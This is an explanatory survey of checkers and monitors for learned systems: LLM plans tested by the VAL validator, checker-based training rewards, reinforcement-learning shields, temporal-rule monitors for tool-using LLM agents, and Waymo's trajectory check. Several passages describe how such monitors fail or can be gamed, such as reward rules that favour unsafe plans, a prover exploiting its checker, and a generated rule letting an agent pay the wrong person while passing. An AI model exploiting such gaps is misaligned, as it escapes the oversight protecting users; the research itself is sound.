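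KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis to Go players, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger at the same speed and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This claim is about ordinary games, which the 2022 network already played far better than any human. To count as a repair, the new network would have to withstand, at high visit counts, a fresh adversary trained against it. None of the defences that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues attacked in this way held up.

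## Language models trained or corrected by plan checkers

KataGo's training loop had one exact signal, the result of a finished game. A planning problem written in PDDL offers more, because a checker can test every step of a proposed plan. A language model can write such a plan without any search, but the plan isn't guaranteed to be valid. Some researchers therefore run the checker each time the model is used, returning any errors to the model until a plan passes. Others run it during training, so that the model produces more valid plans by itself.

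### How VAL tests a plan

The standard checker is VAL, which Richard Howey and Derek Long presented in 2003 as the validation tool of the International Planning Competition. It takes a PDDL domain, a problem and a plan, and checks the plan's actions in order, starting from the initial facts. Suppose a language model proposes the four-action delivery over the closed bridge: load, drive to the riverside, drive to the village, unload. Loading requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same place. They are, so VAL applies the effects of loading. The first drive requires the truck at the depot, a road and an `open` fact, and all three are present. The second drive fails because there is no `(open riverside village)`, although the truck is at the riverside and the road exists. VAL reports that step 3 fails and which precondition is missing. If every step had passed, VAL would then have checked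 the goal.

Most invalid plans from language models contain an action whose preconditions don't hold. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four older models planning problems in ordinary language, without showing them the PDDL files, and checked their plans with VAL. Of the plans that failed, 89% had this fault. Far fewer contained only legal actions but missed the goal.

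### Returning the errors until a plan passes

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scheme for using a checker alongside a language model. The model proposes a plan, a set of critics tests it, and the problems they find go into the next prompt. The loop ends when a plan passes every critic. If the critics are sound, the system is sound too, however bad the model's proposals are. Completeness depends on the model, since the loop can only accept a plan that the model proposes.

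Kambhampati and colleagues did not trust the model alone because, in their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. Their benchmark, PlanBench, includes Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, and Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with misleading names for its actions and facts. Without an example in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus, the best model they tried, solved 356 of 600 Blocksworld problems and none of the 600 Mystery versions. Since the names make no difference to a classical planner, the researchers concluded that the models were retrieving something close to plans they had seen in training rather than planning.

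They also found that a language model can't replace the checker. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, it did worse than with a single attempt, because it rejected correct colourings and went on to wrong ones. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found a similar problem when they added a critic, a second call to the same model, to agents that act one step at a time. The critic left the share of runs that ended in an illegal action almost unchanged (66% compared with 67%), and its rejections used up the step budget in 15% of runs. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), an earlier essay, argues that people are most easily misled about a model's ability to check its own work in tasks such as essay writing, where nobody can write a sound checker to compare the model with.

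A weak model can perform well when paired with a sound checker. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) ran GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, for up to 50 rounds with a checker. It reached 97% for $2.48 in total, better than a much more expensive reasoning model did on its own. More attempts don't cause the overestimates described in the first section, because VAL's verdicts contain no random error that could make a bad plan pass.

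How much repeated attempts help depends on how the failures are distributed across problems, because the 12% success rate is an average. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 12% chance of success, 50 attempts at a problem would produce at least one success 99.8% of the time. If the model always solved the same 12% of problems and never solved the rest, 50 attempts would solve no more problems than one attempt. Real models fall somewhere in between. The checker's error messages are meant to make the next attempt more likely to succeed than a retry without feedback.

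The loop also has no good way to stop when a problem has no solution. VAL can reject a thousand plans without showing that the next one will fail too, so somebody has to limit the number of attempts. The model rarely recognises that a problem is unsolvable. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks, and their models recognised that no plan existed in only 32 of 360 attempts.

### Teaching a model with the checker's reports

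*Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La and colleagues, 2025) introduced PDDL-Instruct, a two-phase training method that uses reports from the plan checker VAL to train language models. Running the checker only when a model is in use doesn't improve the model, so it may repeat its mistakes.

In the first, the model studies finished plans with explanations of why each action is or isn't valid. Some of the plans are deliberately wrong. They include an action whose precondition isn't met, apply an effect incorrectly, change a fact that should have stayed the same, or end without reaching the goal.

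In the second phase, the model writes its own plans as a chain of states and actions. For the delivery, it would write the starting facts, then "load", then the facts after loading, and so on. VAL checks each link, so it can also catch errors in the states, such as a parcel still listed at the depot after the truck has picked it up. The feedback is either binary (valid or invalid) or detailed, with the failed precondition or the wrong effect. Training then adjusts the model twice, first using the individual links and VAL's feedback on them, then using the whole plan and whether it is valid. The model then writes new plans, and the cycle repeats up to 15 times. In the final test, the model gets no feedback, and VAL is used only to check its answers.

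The table shows the percentage of plans from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, that were valid on 100 test problems per domain. The Logistics domain involves moving packages by truck and aeroplane.

| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| First phase only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
| Second phase only, detailed feedback | 72 | 17 | 45 |
| Both phases, binary feedback | 89 | 49 | 72 |
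| Both phases, detailed feedback | 94 | 64 | 79 |

The gains over the untrained model are very large, but it is harder to tell how much of them came from the checker. Adding the second phase raises Logistics from 23% to 79%, but that phase also adds new problems and more training, and no row has the extra training without VAL. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the content of the feedback. Detailed feedback is better by 5, 15 and 7 points. With 100 problems per domain, the smallest of these differences could be chance, but GPT-4 showed the same pattern in all three domains. So it seems to help that VAL identifies which precondition failed instead of only reporting a failure.

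### Using the checker as a reward

*Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymPlan, which trains a model to plan household tasks for a robot, such as attaching a camera to a tripod. Its checker is a purpose-built program that works on the same principle as VAL. It reads the objects, initial facts and goal from a task file and the preconditions and effects of actions from a library, then tests a plan in milliseconds. A full physics simulation would be too slow for the many thousands of plans that training requires.

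When VAL finds an illegal action, the plan has failed. SymPlan's checker records the error and continues to the end, because training needs to distinguish bad plans from slightly less bad ones. Suppose a robot has to put a candle into a closed basket and skips the step of opening it. The goal may still count as reached, but the error stays on record. The checker then reports what fraction of the goal's conditions hold at the end (G), whether all of them hold, and whether any action was illegal. The reward for the plan is

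R = −0.5 + 2.5 · G − 1 (if any action was illegal) + 0.5 (if the whole goal holds)

| Plan | G | Illegal action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the goal, illegally | 0.5 | Yes | −0.25 |
| Half the goal, legally | 0.5 | No | 0.75 |
| The whole goal, illegally | 1 | Yes | 1.5 |
| The whole goal, legally | 1 | No | 2.5 |

A valid plan always scores highest, and partial progress earns partial credit, so the model can learn from problems it can't yet solve. But the formula gives the same score, 1.5, to a legal plan that achieves 80% of the goal and an illegal plan that achieves all of it. And once a plan contains one illegal action, further illegal actions add no penalty.

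Shi and colleagues first used the checker as a filter. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, wrote several plans for each task. They kept the shortest valid plan, dropped tasks that had none, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the remaining plans. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward above, using eight attempts per task. Once the model reliably produced valid plans, they added a reward for short answers, which applied only to plans that passed without errors.

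On 97 held-out tasks, each set up for a one-armed and a two-armed robot where possible, the share of valid plans rose from 77.3% for the original model to 92.3% after imitation and 96.2% after reinforcement learning. The length reward brought it to 97.3% and cut the average answer from 999 tokens (short pieces of text) to 207. Imitation combined filtering with copying a stronger model, and without a comparison with unfiltered examples, their effects can't be separated. The checker's effect is easier to see in reinforcement learning, where it supplied the learning signal. The share of plans that reached the goal, legally or not, rose only from 95.9% to 96.2%, but the illegal plans among them, which the penalty was meant to discourage, nearly disappeared. Shi and colleagues also used these 97 tasks to monitor the reinforcement learning, so the final figures may slightly overstate the model's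 performance.

Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) tested the checker's contribution more directly in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They trained a small model, Qwen-3-1.7B, to imitate a classical planner on 40,000 examples from ten domains. After one pass through examples in a compact notation, 51.9% of its plans were valid. One copy of this model then imitated the planner for two more passes and reached 72.2%. Another copy instead spent one pass on reinforcement learning, with rewards from the plan checker VAL, and reached 78.1%, although that pass took about five times as long as an imitation pass.

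Nearly all of the checker's overall advantage comes from one domain, Blocksworld, where the imitating copy fell to 4% and the copy trained with VAL reached 92%. Averaged over the other nine domains, imitation was slightly ahead, by 79.8% to 76.6%. In a domain about parking cars, the VAL-trained copy scored only 14%, compared with 62% for the imitating copy. These are single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. The results support the claim that a checker can replace many of the planner's example solutions, but not that training on its verdicts generally works better than imitation.

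Neither copy could plan in a new domain. Every version of the model scored 0% on 500 problems from two domains outside the training set. Most of the actions were legal, but the plans went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal. VAL's reward was +1 for a valid plan, +0.1 for a legal plan that missed the goal, −0.1 for an illegal one and 0 for text that wasn't a plan, so legal wandering earned a small reward. That can't be the main cause, because the model that had only imitated plans also wandered. Verma and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer because PDDL-Instruct improved results in all three of its domains, but their results don't separate domains used in training from new ones.

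### Language models against classical planners

Meanwhile, the largest models have become much better at planning without this special training. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; extended in 2026) compared language models with three classical planners on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. Each language model got one attempt per problem, with no tools, and VAL checked the answer. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track at the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234. GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245.

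These problems are far harder than the ones on which earlier models failed. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while the new ones have up to 477. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 new problems, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Several of the newer models' valid plans have more than 200 steps.

Corrêa and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the Mystery Blocksworld test, replacing every name with a random string. The number of problems GPT-5 solved fell from 205 to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only from 245 to 231. The table shows Gemini's gains and losses in each domain, out of 45 problems.

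| Domain | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | Did Gemini recognise the domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 31 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 16 | 15 | No |
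| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 38 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |

Classical planners still lead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, and narrowly in Transport. Gemini does best in domains with repetitive plans, such as Childsnack and Spanner. Its overall lead of 11 problems is small given only one attempt at each, and choosing the best of the three planners for each domain in advance would have solved 253. Combining the two approaches is attractive because their strengths differ so much. Running Gemini and all three planners on every problem, and keeping any plan that passes VAL, would solve at least 282 of the 360.

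The last column suggests that recall doesn't explain most of Gemini's result with random names. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often identified four of the domains from their structure alone, for example by noticing that a puzzle about pushing things around a grid must be Sokoban. It could then have drawn on solutions from its training data. But if this had raised its score with random names, the loss from those names should have been smaller in the four recognised domains than in the others, and it lost seven problems in each group. Recognition may still have helped in both versions of the familiar domains, and Gemini may have recognised some domains without writing it down.

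Language models compare much less favourably with classical planners in the computing resources they use. A classical planner runs on a single processor core and typically finishes within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved only 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Gemini sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on one problem with random names. Corrêa and colleagues say the language models use orders of magnitude more energy. They tested only whether a model could find any valid plan, and classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

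The claim that language models can't plan is now wrong as a general statement, though it reasonably described the models of 2023 and early 2024. There is still good reason to use a checker. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and without VAL a user would have no reliable way to tell which of its answers were correct.

### Legal steps and reachable goals

Total scores can also hide a more specific weakness. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave open models 1,040 planning questions of eight types. Some are about which actions are possible now, or what an action changes. Others are about whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts every plan must make true on the way to the goal.

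They then asked how many separate abilities it takes to explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, with a separate difficulty on each for every question:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and b₁ and b₂ are the difficulties. Because the two factors are multiplied, a high value on one can't make up for a low value on the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first factor and 10% on the second answers correctly only 9% of the time. A version that let strength in one ability offset weakness in the other predicted held-out answers hardly better than a version with a single ability.

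Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which covers legal actions and their immediate effects, from structural enumeration, which covers what can be reached at all. Larger models and longer reasoning improved results on operational reasoning but barely improved them on structural enumeration. Giving the models files to track visited states and dead ends didn't help much either.

Operational reasoning is almost exactly what VAL tests, which may explain several of the earlier results. VAL's step-by-step reports can teach a model to keep its actions legal, but they contain no information about states that no plan can reach. Belcamino and colleagues' model made mostly legal moves in new domains without reaching the goal, and the models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues almost never identified unsolvable tasks.

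Gemini's score does not necessarily conflict with this. In many domains, a model can find a valid plan by following a recipe carefully. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers, which takes hundreds of correct steps but doesn't require searching through the possible states. Mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out, and Gemini was well behind there. This explanation is only a guess, and recipes can't account for everything, since the largest gap was in Rovers. Huang and colleagues tested models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the second ability may also have improved in the largest models.

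### What a passed plan leaves open

A plan that passes VAL is valid under the PDDL file, whether it came from a classical planner, a trained model or a guess. If the file leaves out a weight limit on the village road, VAL will accept a plan that sends an overloaded truck along it.

Such an omission does more harm in training than at use time, because it can make the model propose bad plans more often, not just let through the ones it happens to propose. Suppose SymPlan's rules for cooking a meal didn't require the robot to turn off the stove. The filter keeps the shortest of the larger model's valid plans, so it would tend to select plans that leave the stove on, and the smaller model would learn to do the same. The reward wouldn't correct this, because turning off the stove would add nothing to the score.

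This case is hypothetical, and Shi and colleagues report nothing like it. But their test scores couldn't reveal it, because the same checker supplied the reward and scored the tests. An independent test would need rules from another source, or trials in a real kitchen. A later section describes a theorem prover that did learn to exploit a gap in its proof checker.

The rules can also be wrong because a model wrote them, as a later section discusses. Shi and colleagues drafted task files from 50 videos. The checker could run all 50 drafts, but only 36 matched the official version in substance. Some of the differences were irrelevant details, but a file that runs without errors can evidently still describe a different task.

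Finally, a checker can stop a bad plan only if it sees the plan before anyone carries it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also had their models act one step at a time in a simulated world, where an illegal action ended the run. The models could look at the current state at any time, but did so before only 7% of their actions. The best success rate was 40%, down from 78% for complete plans written in advance, and about two-thirds of the runs on solvable tasks ended in an illegal action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that a sound validator should stop such actions before they happen, and that the model shouldn't decide whether to check.

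## Shields: monitors that restrict a learning agent

A shield looks ahead and blocks any action after which an accident could become unavoidable. Checking only whether an agent's next action is legal can reveal the danger too late. A car speeding towards a cliff breaks no rule until it goes over the edge, when braking can no longer help. Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields for ordinary control systems in 2015. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning, where some of the actions an agent tries out can be dangerous.

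### Computing a shield on a small grid

A robot and a cart share nine cells. Eight form a loop around a pillar, and the ninth, D, is a dead end next to cell 4.

```
1  2  3
8  #  4  D
7  6  5
```

In each turn, the robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and then the cart does the same. Neither can move diagonally. They collide if they are ever in the same cell.

The first step is to write the safety rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so the rule here is G ¬*collision*. A rule can also cover several steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give one robot the rule that it must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, which is written G ¬(*bomb* ∧ X *bomb* ∧ X X *bomb*). Their shields enforce only safety rules, meaning rules for which any violation is certain after a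 finite number of steps. "The robot eventually reaches cell 7" is not a safety rule, because the robot could still get there after any number of steps.

The second step is to build an abstract model of the environment. The model lists everything the environment might do next, but not how likely each possibility is. In the model, the cart can stay where it is or move to any neighbouring cell. The model can leave out the robot's task and rewards, but it must include every possible event that is relevant to the rule.

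The third step treats the rule and the model as a game in which the cart tries to cause a collision and the robot tries to avoid one forever. The game has 9 × 9 = 81 positions, 9 of which are collisions. The program first removes those 9. It then removes every position in which, whatever the robot does, the cart can reply with a move that leads to a removed position, and it repeats this until there are no more to remove.

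In the first round, it removes the position with the robot in D and the cart in cell 4. If the robot stays, the cart can enter D, and if the robot leaves, it runs into the cart. In the second round, it removes the two positions with the robot in D and the cart in cell 3 or 5. If the robot moves to cell 4, the cart can hit it there, and if the robot stays, the cart can move to cell 4, which produces the position removed in the first round. The third round removes nothing, because the robot can still leave D and escape around the loop when the cart is in cell 2 or 6. The 69 remaining positions are the winning region, from which the robot can stay safe forever.

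Finally, the shield allows a move only if every possible reply by the cart leaves the game in the winning region. The table applies this rule when the robot is in cell 4.

| Cart's cell | Allowed moves | Blocked moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay, 3, 5, D | None |
| 2 | Stay, 5 | 3, D |
| 3 | 5 | Stay, 3, D |

With the cart in cell 2, it is unsafe for the robot to move into D. The cart needs three turns to reach the robot there, but its first move, to cell 3, cuts off the way out. A monitor that checked only one turn ahead would have allowed the robot to enter.

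The restriction follows from solving the game, so nobody had to write a rule about dead ends. Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Their game has 602 states, and the resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, although the rule doesn't mention that limit. They also prove that a shield computed this way blocks no more than it has to, given the model.

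### Filtering the options or correcting the choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. For example, when the robot is in cell 4 and the cart is in cell 2, a preemptive shield lets the robot either stay or move to cell 5. If the robot chooses D under a post-posed shield, the shield might replace D with the move to cell 5.

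The two kinds are equally safe, but they affect learning differently. Under a preemptive shield, the robot never tries D in this position, so it learns nothing about that move. In effect, it learns in a smaller world where the dangerous moves don't exist. Learning algorithms that would converge on the best policy without a shield still converge on the best policy available in this smaller world, provided the agent can observe the shield's internal state.

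Under a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide what the robot should learn when it chooses D and ends up in cell 5. The designer can penalise the choice, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Or the designer can credit D with the reward for moving to cell 5, but the robot may then learn to choose D as another way of getting there, which would be disastrous without the shield. So the shield has to stay on after training. One practical advantage of a post-posed shield is that it also works on a finished policy that nobody can retrain.

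Many shields replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or a fixed fallback, which can send the agent on a long detour. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, instead simulate the safe options a few steps ahead and use the results to guide the agent's choice. In their grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

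### Violations and learning speed

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. In the grid worlds, only the unshielded robots had episodes with a negative total reward. The shielded car never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent scored about the same with the shield as without it.

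Shielded agents also tended to learn faster, except in Seaquest. The clearest evidence comes from the tank, where agents with and without a shield both reached the best policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner. In the grid worlds, one reason for the faster learning is that a single correction can teach the agent about two or more actions. However, penalties for corrected choices could hurt performance. In the grid with the opponent, the only robot to find the best path received no penalties. It submitted a ranking of three moves, and the shield took the first safe one.

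These shields rule out every violation that the model allows, however unlikely. In many environments, no policy can meet that standard. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use a model with probabilities. Their main test was Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and tries not to get caught by ghosts. They first recorded how often ghosts in small mazes moved in each direction, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. From these counts they calculated, for each move, the lowest achievable probability of getting caught within the next ten steps. Their δ-shield allows a move *a* if

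δ · risk(*a*) ≤ risk(safest move)

If the safest move has a 2% risk and δ = 0.5, the shield allows moves with a risk of up to 4%. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest moves, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

The table shows averages over 300 training games. Pac-Man gains 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 for each step and 500 for getting caught.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Wins, no shield | Wins, shield |
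|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Every game ends in a win or a capture, and even with the shield, the ghosts caught Pac-Man in 16% of games in the smallest maze and in practically all games in the largest. In the largest maze, Pac-Man survived long enough to collect many more dots, but several ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround a player, and the shield doesn't look that far ahead. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

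Jansen and colleagues also conclude that shielded agents need far fewer games to learn. The scores don't fully separate what an agent has learned from the protection its shield provides, because a shield would keep even an untrained Pac-Man alive for longer. A cleaner test would give both trained agents the same shield and compare their scores.

### Keeping the total risk within a limit

A δ-shield limits the risk of each move but not of the whole run. If it allows a 2% risk at each of 50 steps, the chance of at least one accident is 64%. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this. Their calculation assumes the agent will make the safest possible choices after the current move, but nothing forces it to.

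Heck, Macák and colleagues prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that no shield of the usual kind can keep the total risk within a limit without restricting some policies that are already safe enough. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right room. Each room has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a collision, and the limit allows collisions in up to half of all runs. A robot that takes only one of the shortcuts stays within the limit, but a robot that takes both always collides. When the robot tries to take the left shortcut, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the right room. The shield therefore has to forbid at least one of the shortcuts, even to a robot that would never have used the other.

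Heck and colleagues solve this by committing to one choice, such as allowing only the left shortcut, and then allowing as much as possible without breaking the limit. They build up such a shield from logs of earlier runs or while the agent is operating. They tested it on two simulated drone-delivery tasks, with about 1,900 and 87,000 states. The table gives the results for an agent that ignores safety, with a risk limit of 20%. The δ-shield in the table is a variant that limits how far a move's risk can exceed that of the safest move.

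| Shield | Risk, smaller task | Actions allowed | Risk, larger task | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Classical (no avoidable risk) | 0% | 21% | 0% | 16% |
| δ-shield | 24% | 100% | 14% | 92% |
| New shield, built from logs | 20% | 66% | 20% | 74% |
| New shield, built while running | 16% | 54% | 20% | 73% |

On the smaller task, the δ-shield had no effect. On the larger one, it outperformed the new shields by staying within the limit while allowing more actions, but its design did not guarantee this. The new shields processed at least 700 queries per second, which is fast enough for many uses. But 87,000 states is far fewer than the roughly 10¹² in Jansen and colleagues' largest Pac-Man model. They could handle that model only by looking ten steps ahead and giving up the overall guarantee.

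*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a different obstacle, the work of writing the model. It generates both the model and the shield automatically for a family of small grid worlds. In one of these, an agent can slip into lava. Shielded agents had only a few accidents and reached high rewards early. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, so a good reward did not mean that the agent was behaving safely.

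### What the guarantee depends on

A classical shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, during or after training, whatever it has learned. This holds if the agent starts in the winning region, the shield stays on and three further conditions are met. The rule must express what people want to prevent, because a shield, like a planner, is sound only relative to its specification. The model must include everything the environment can do, and the shield must receive the correct state. The agent's own neural network does not have to be reliable, which is the main attraction of a shield. But each condition becomes uncertain when a learned component has to meet it.

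Of the conditions a shield depends on, researchers have most studied the accuracy of its model. Suppose a program learned how the cart moves from logs of days when the cart was heavily loaded and never moved more than one cell per turn, but the cart can move two cells when empty. If the robot is in cell 4 and the empty cart is in cell 2, the shield allows the robot to stay, and the cart hits it. Alshiekh and colleagues require their shield to work only in environments that match the model, so they count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, and the shield blocks nothing from then on.

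Learned probabilities can also understate risk. If a robot has crossed a wet patch 100 times without slipping, the simplest estimate of the risk is zero. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace such estimates with confidence intervals. Their formula gives a 95% interval of 0 to 3.6% for the wet patch, and the shield uses the worst value, 3.6%. The intervals for a whole environment must be wider, so that all of them are likely to be correct at once.

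Their shield also avoids the two-room problem by having the agent divide a risk budget in advance. A robot that plans to take the left shortcut assigns the whole budget to the left room before the coin toss, so it has none for the right room. The agent can therefore run any sufficiently safe policy unchanged, as long as it declares where it will take risks.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared this shield with one based on simple estimates in six simulated tasks, including two versions of Pac-Man. The simple version often missed the required level of safety when it had a small or moderate number of samples. The cautious version always met it, but earned less reward until it had more data, and in one Pac-Man task it couldn't produce a shield from the smallest samples. They measured safety over only 15 games per setting, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence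 than the measurements. The proof also requires someone to supply either a list of the possible outcomes or a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur, because no number of trials can show that an outcome they never produced is impossible.

*ProSh* (2025) avoids an explicit model by training a network to estimate the risk of each action, but its guarantee depends on how accurate that network is. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could build an accurate enough model of the real world (covered in a later section).

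Perception errors can make a shield fail even when its rule and model are perfect. If a camera network reports the cart in cell 1 when it is in cell 2, the shield allows the robot to enter D, the cart moves to cell 3, and the robot is trapped. Alshiekh and colleagues' Seaquest test avoided this problem because the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent had only the screen images. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on sensors for both.

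In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the network outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. If the set places the cart in cell 1 or 2, a cautious shield would allow only the moves that are safe in both cases, staying or going to cell 5. The guarantee covers one step at a time, so the chance of a miss builds up over a long run, just as permitted risks do. It also depends on how well the calibration data represent the conditions the network will meet. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that error rates learned from a finite sample never exactly match those in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) combines uncertain sensor readings with logical rules to make safer actions more likely. This handles noise better but no longer strictly blocks unsafe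 actions.

### Rules for language-model agents

For language models that use software tools, the rule is often the hardest part of a shield to get right. Most safeguards for these models inspect one call at a time, such as by refusing payments above a certain amount. They can miss harm that arises from a sequence of calls, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing its contents to a stranger. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore tests a monitor that compares the whole record of calls with a temporal rule. The monitor can detect a violation only if the record contains the relevant facts, such as the fact that the email's text came from the confidential file.

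Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), enforces temporal rules while the model is writing, so that the model can't produce a forbidden call. The paper reports that its agents followed the rules in 100% of cases and caused no harm on several benchmarks. It also shows that a language model can write the rules from a policy in ordinary language, which makes the system easier to use but adds a new source of error. For example, if the policy is to check a customer's identity before paying a refund, but the generated rule requires only that some identity check comes first, the agent could check Ann's identity, pay Bob, and still score 100% for following the rules.

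A monitor of this kind can be useful without solving a game. Refusing to send an email usually leaves things as they were, but stopping doesn't always protect a robot or a car. A robot that stops in a dead end, for example, can still be hit by an approaching cart.

### Waymo's check on a learned driving planner

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses a learned model to plan where its cars drive. A separate validation layer in the car then verifies the planned trajectories, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the layer tests every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", which makes it similar to a post-posed shield. Waymo's reason for the layer is that a single network that turns camera images into steering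 commands is hard to understand when it fails. Its head of onboard software also said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

But Waymo also calls the validation layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it isn't just an ordinary program like VAL. Waymo doesn't say in the post which of the layer's decisions follow fixed rules and which come from a trained model, or how often the layer rejects a trajectory.

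Even the parts that are fixed rules need learned inputs. Testing whether a trajectory keeps a safe distance from a cyclist is simple arithmetic once the cyclist's position and speed are known, but neural networks have to estimate these from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar. The car needs another learned model to predict whether the cyclist will turn. The planner and the check may share some of these models. A passage from Waymo's blog, quoted in the forum post *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, describes one learned component that predicts other road users' behaviour, generates the car's trajectories and produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on these signals, an error in that component could affect both the plan and its test. If the perception network misses a cyclist, the cyclist will be missing from both, unless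 the validation layer has its own way of detecting objects.

A driving check also needs a safe alternative when it rejects a plan. A classical shield always has one, because it never lets the agent leave the winning region. *Mosaic* (2026), a research system tested in driving simulations, verifies trajectories from a learned planner and a rule-based one. If both trajectories fail, the car makes an emergency stop, which doesn't have to pass the verifier. Stopping is often the best option left, but on a fast road with traffic close behind, it can cause a crash.

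The public evidence about Waymo mostly concerns the whole car. The company says its safety data show that its cars are making roads safer, but such data can't separate the validation layer's contribution from that of the planner or the sensors. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) links the company's 2025 disclosure to several deadly incidents involving pets. A collision with an animal could mean that the perception system missed it, that the prediction of its path was wrong, that no rule covered it or that the car had no time to stop. To assess the validation layer, outside investigators would need a record of the trajectories it accepted and rejected, and sensor data they could interpret without Waymo's own networks.

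## Classical planners with learned heuristics

A classical planner searches until it reaches the goal, so a wrong estimate from a learned heuristic mostly slows the search, whereas a wrong value can make a Go program lose because it has to stop searching before the end of the game. A good heuristic can let a planner solve problems that planners previously couldn't.

### Greedy search in a one-way corridor

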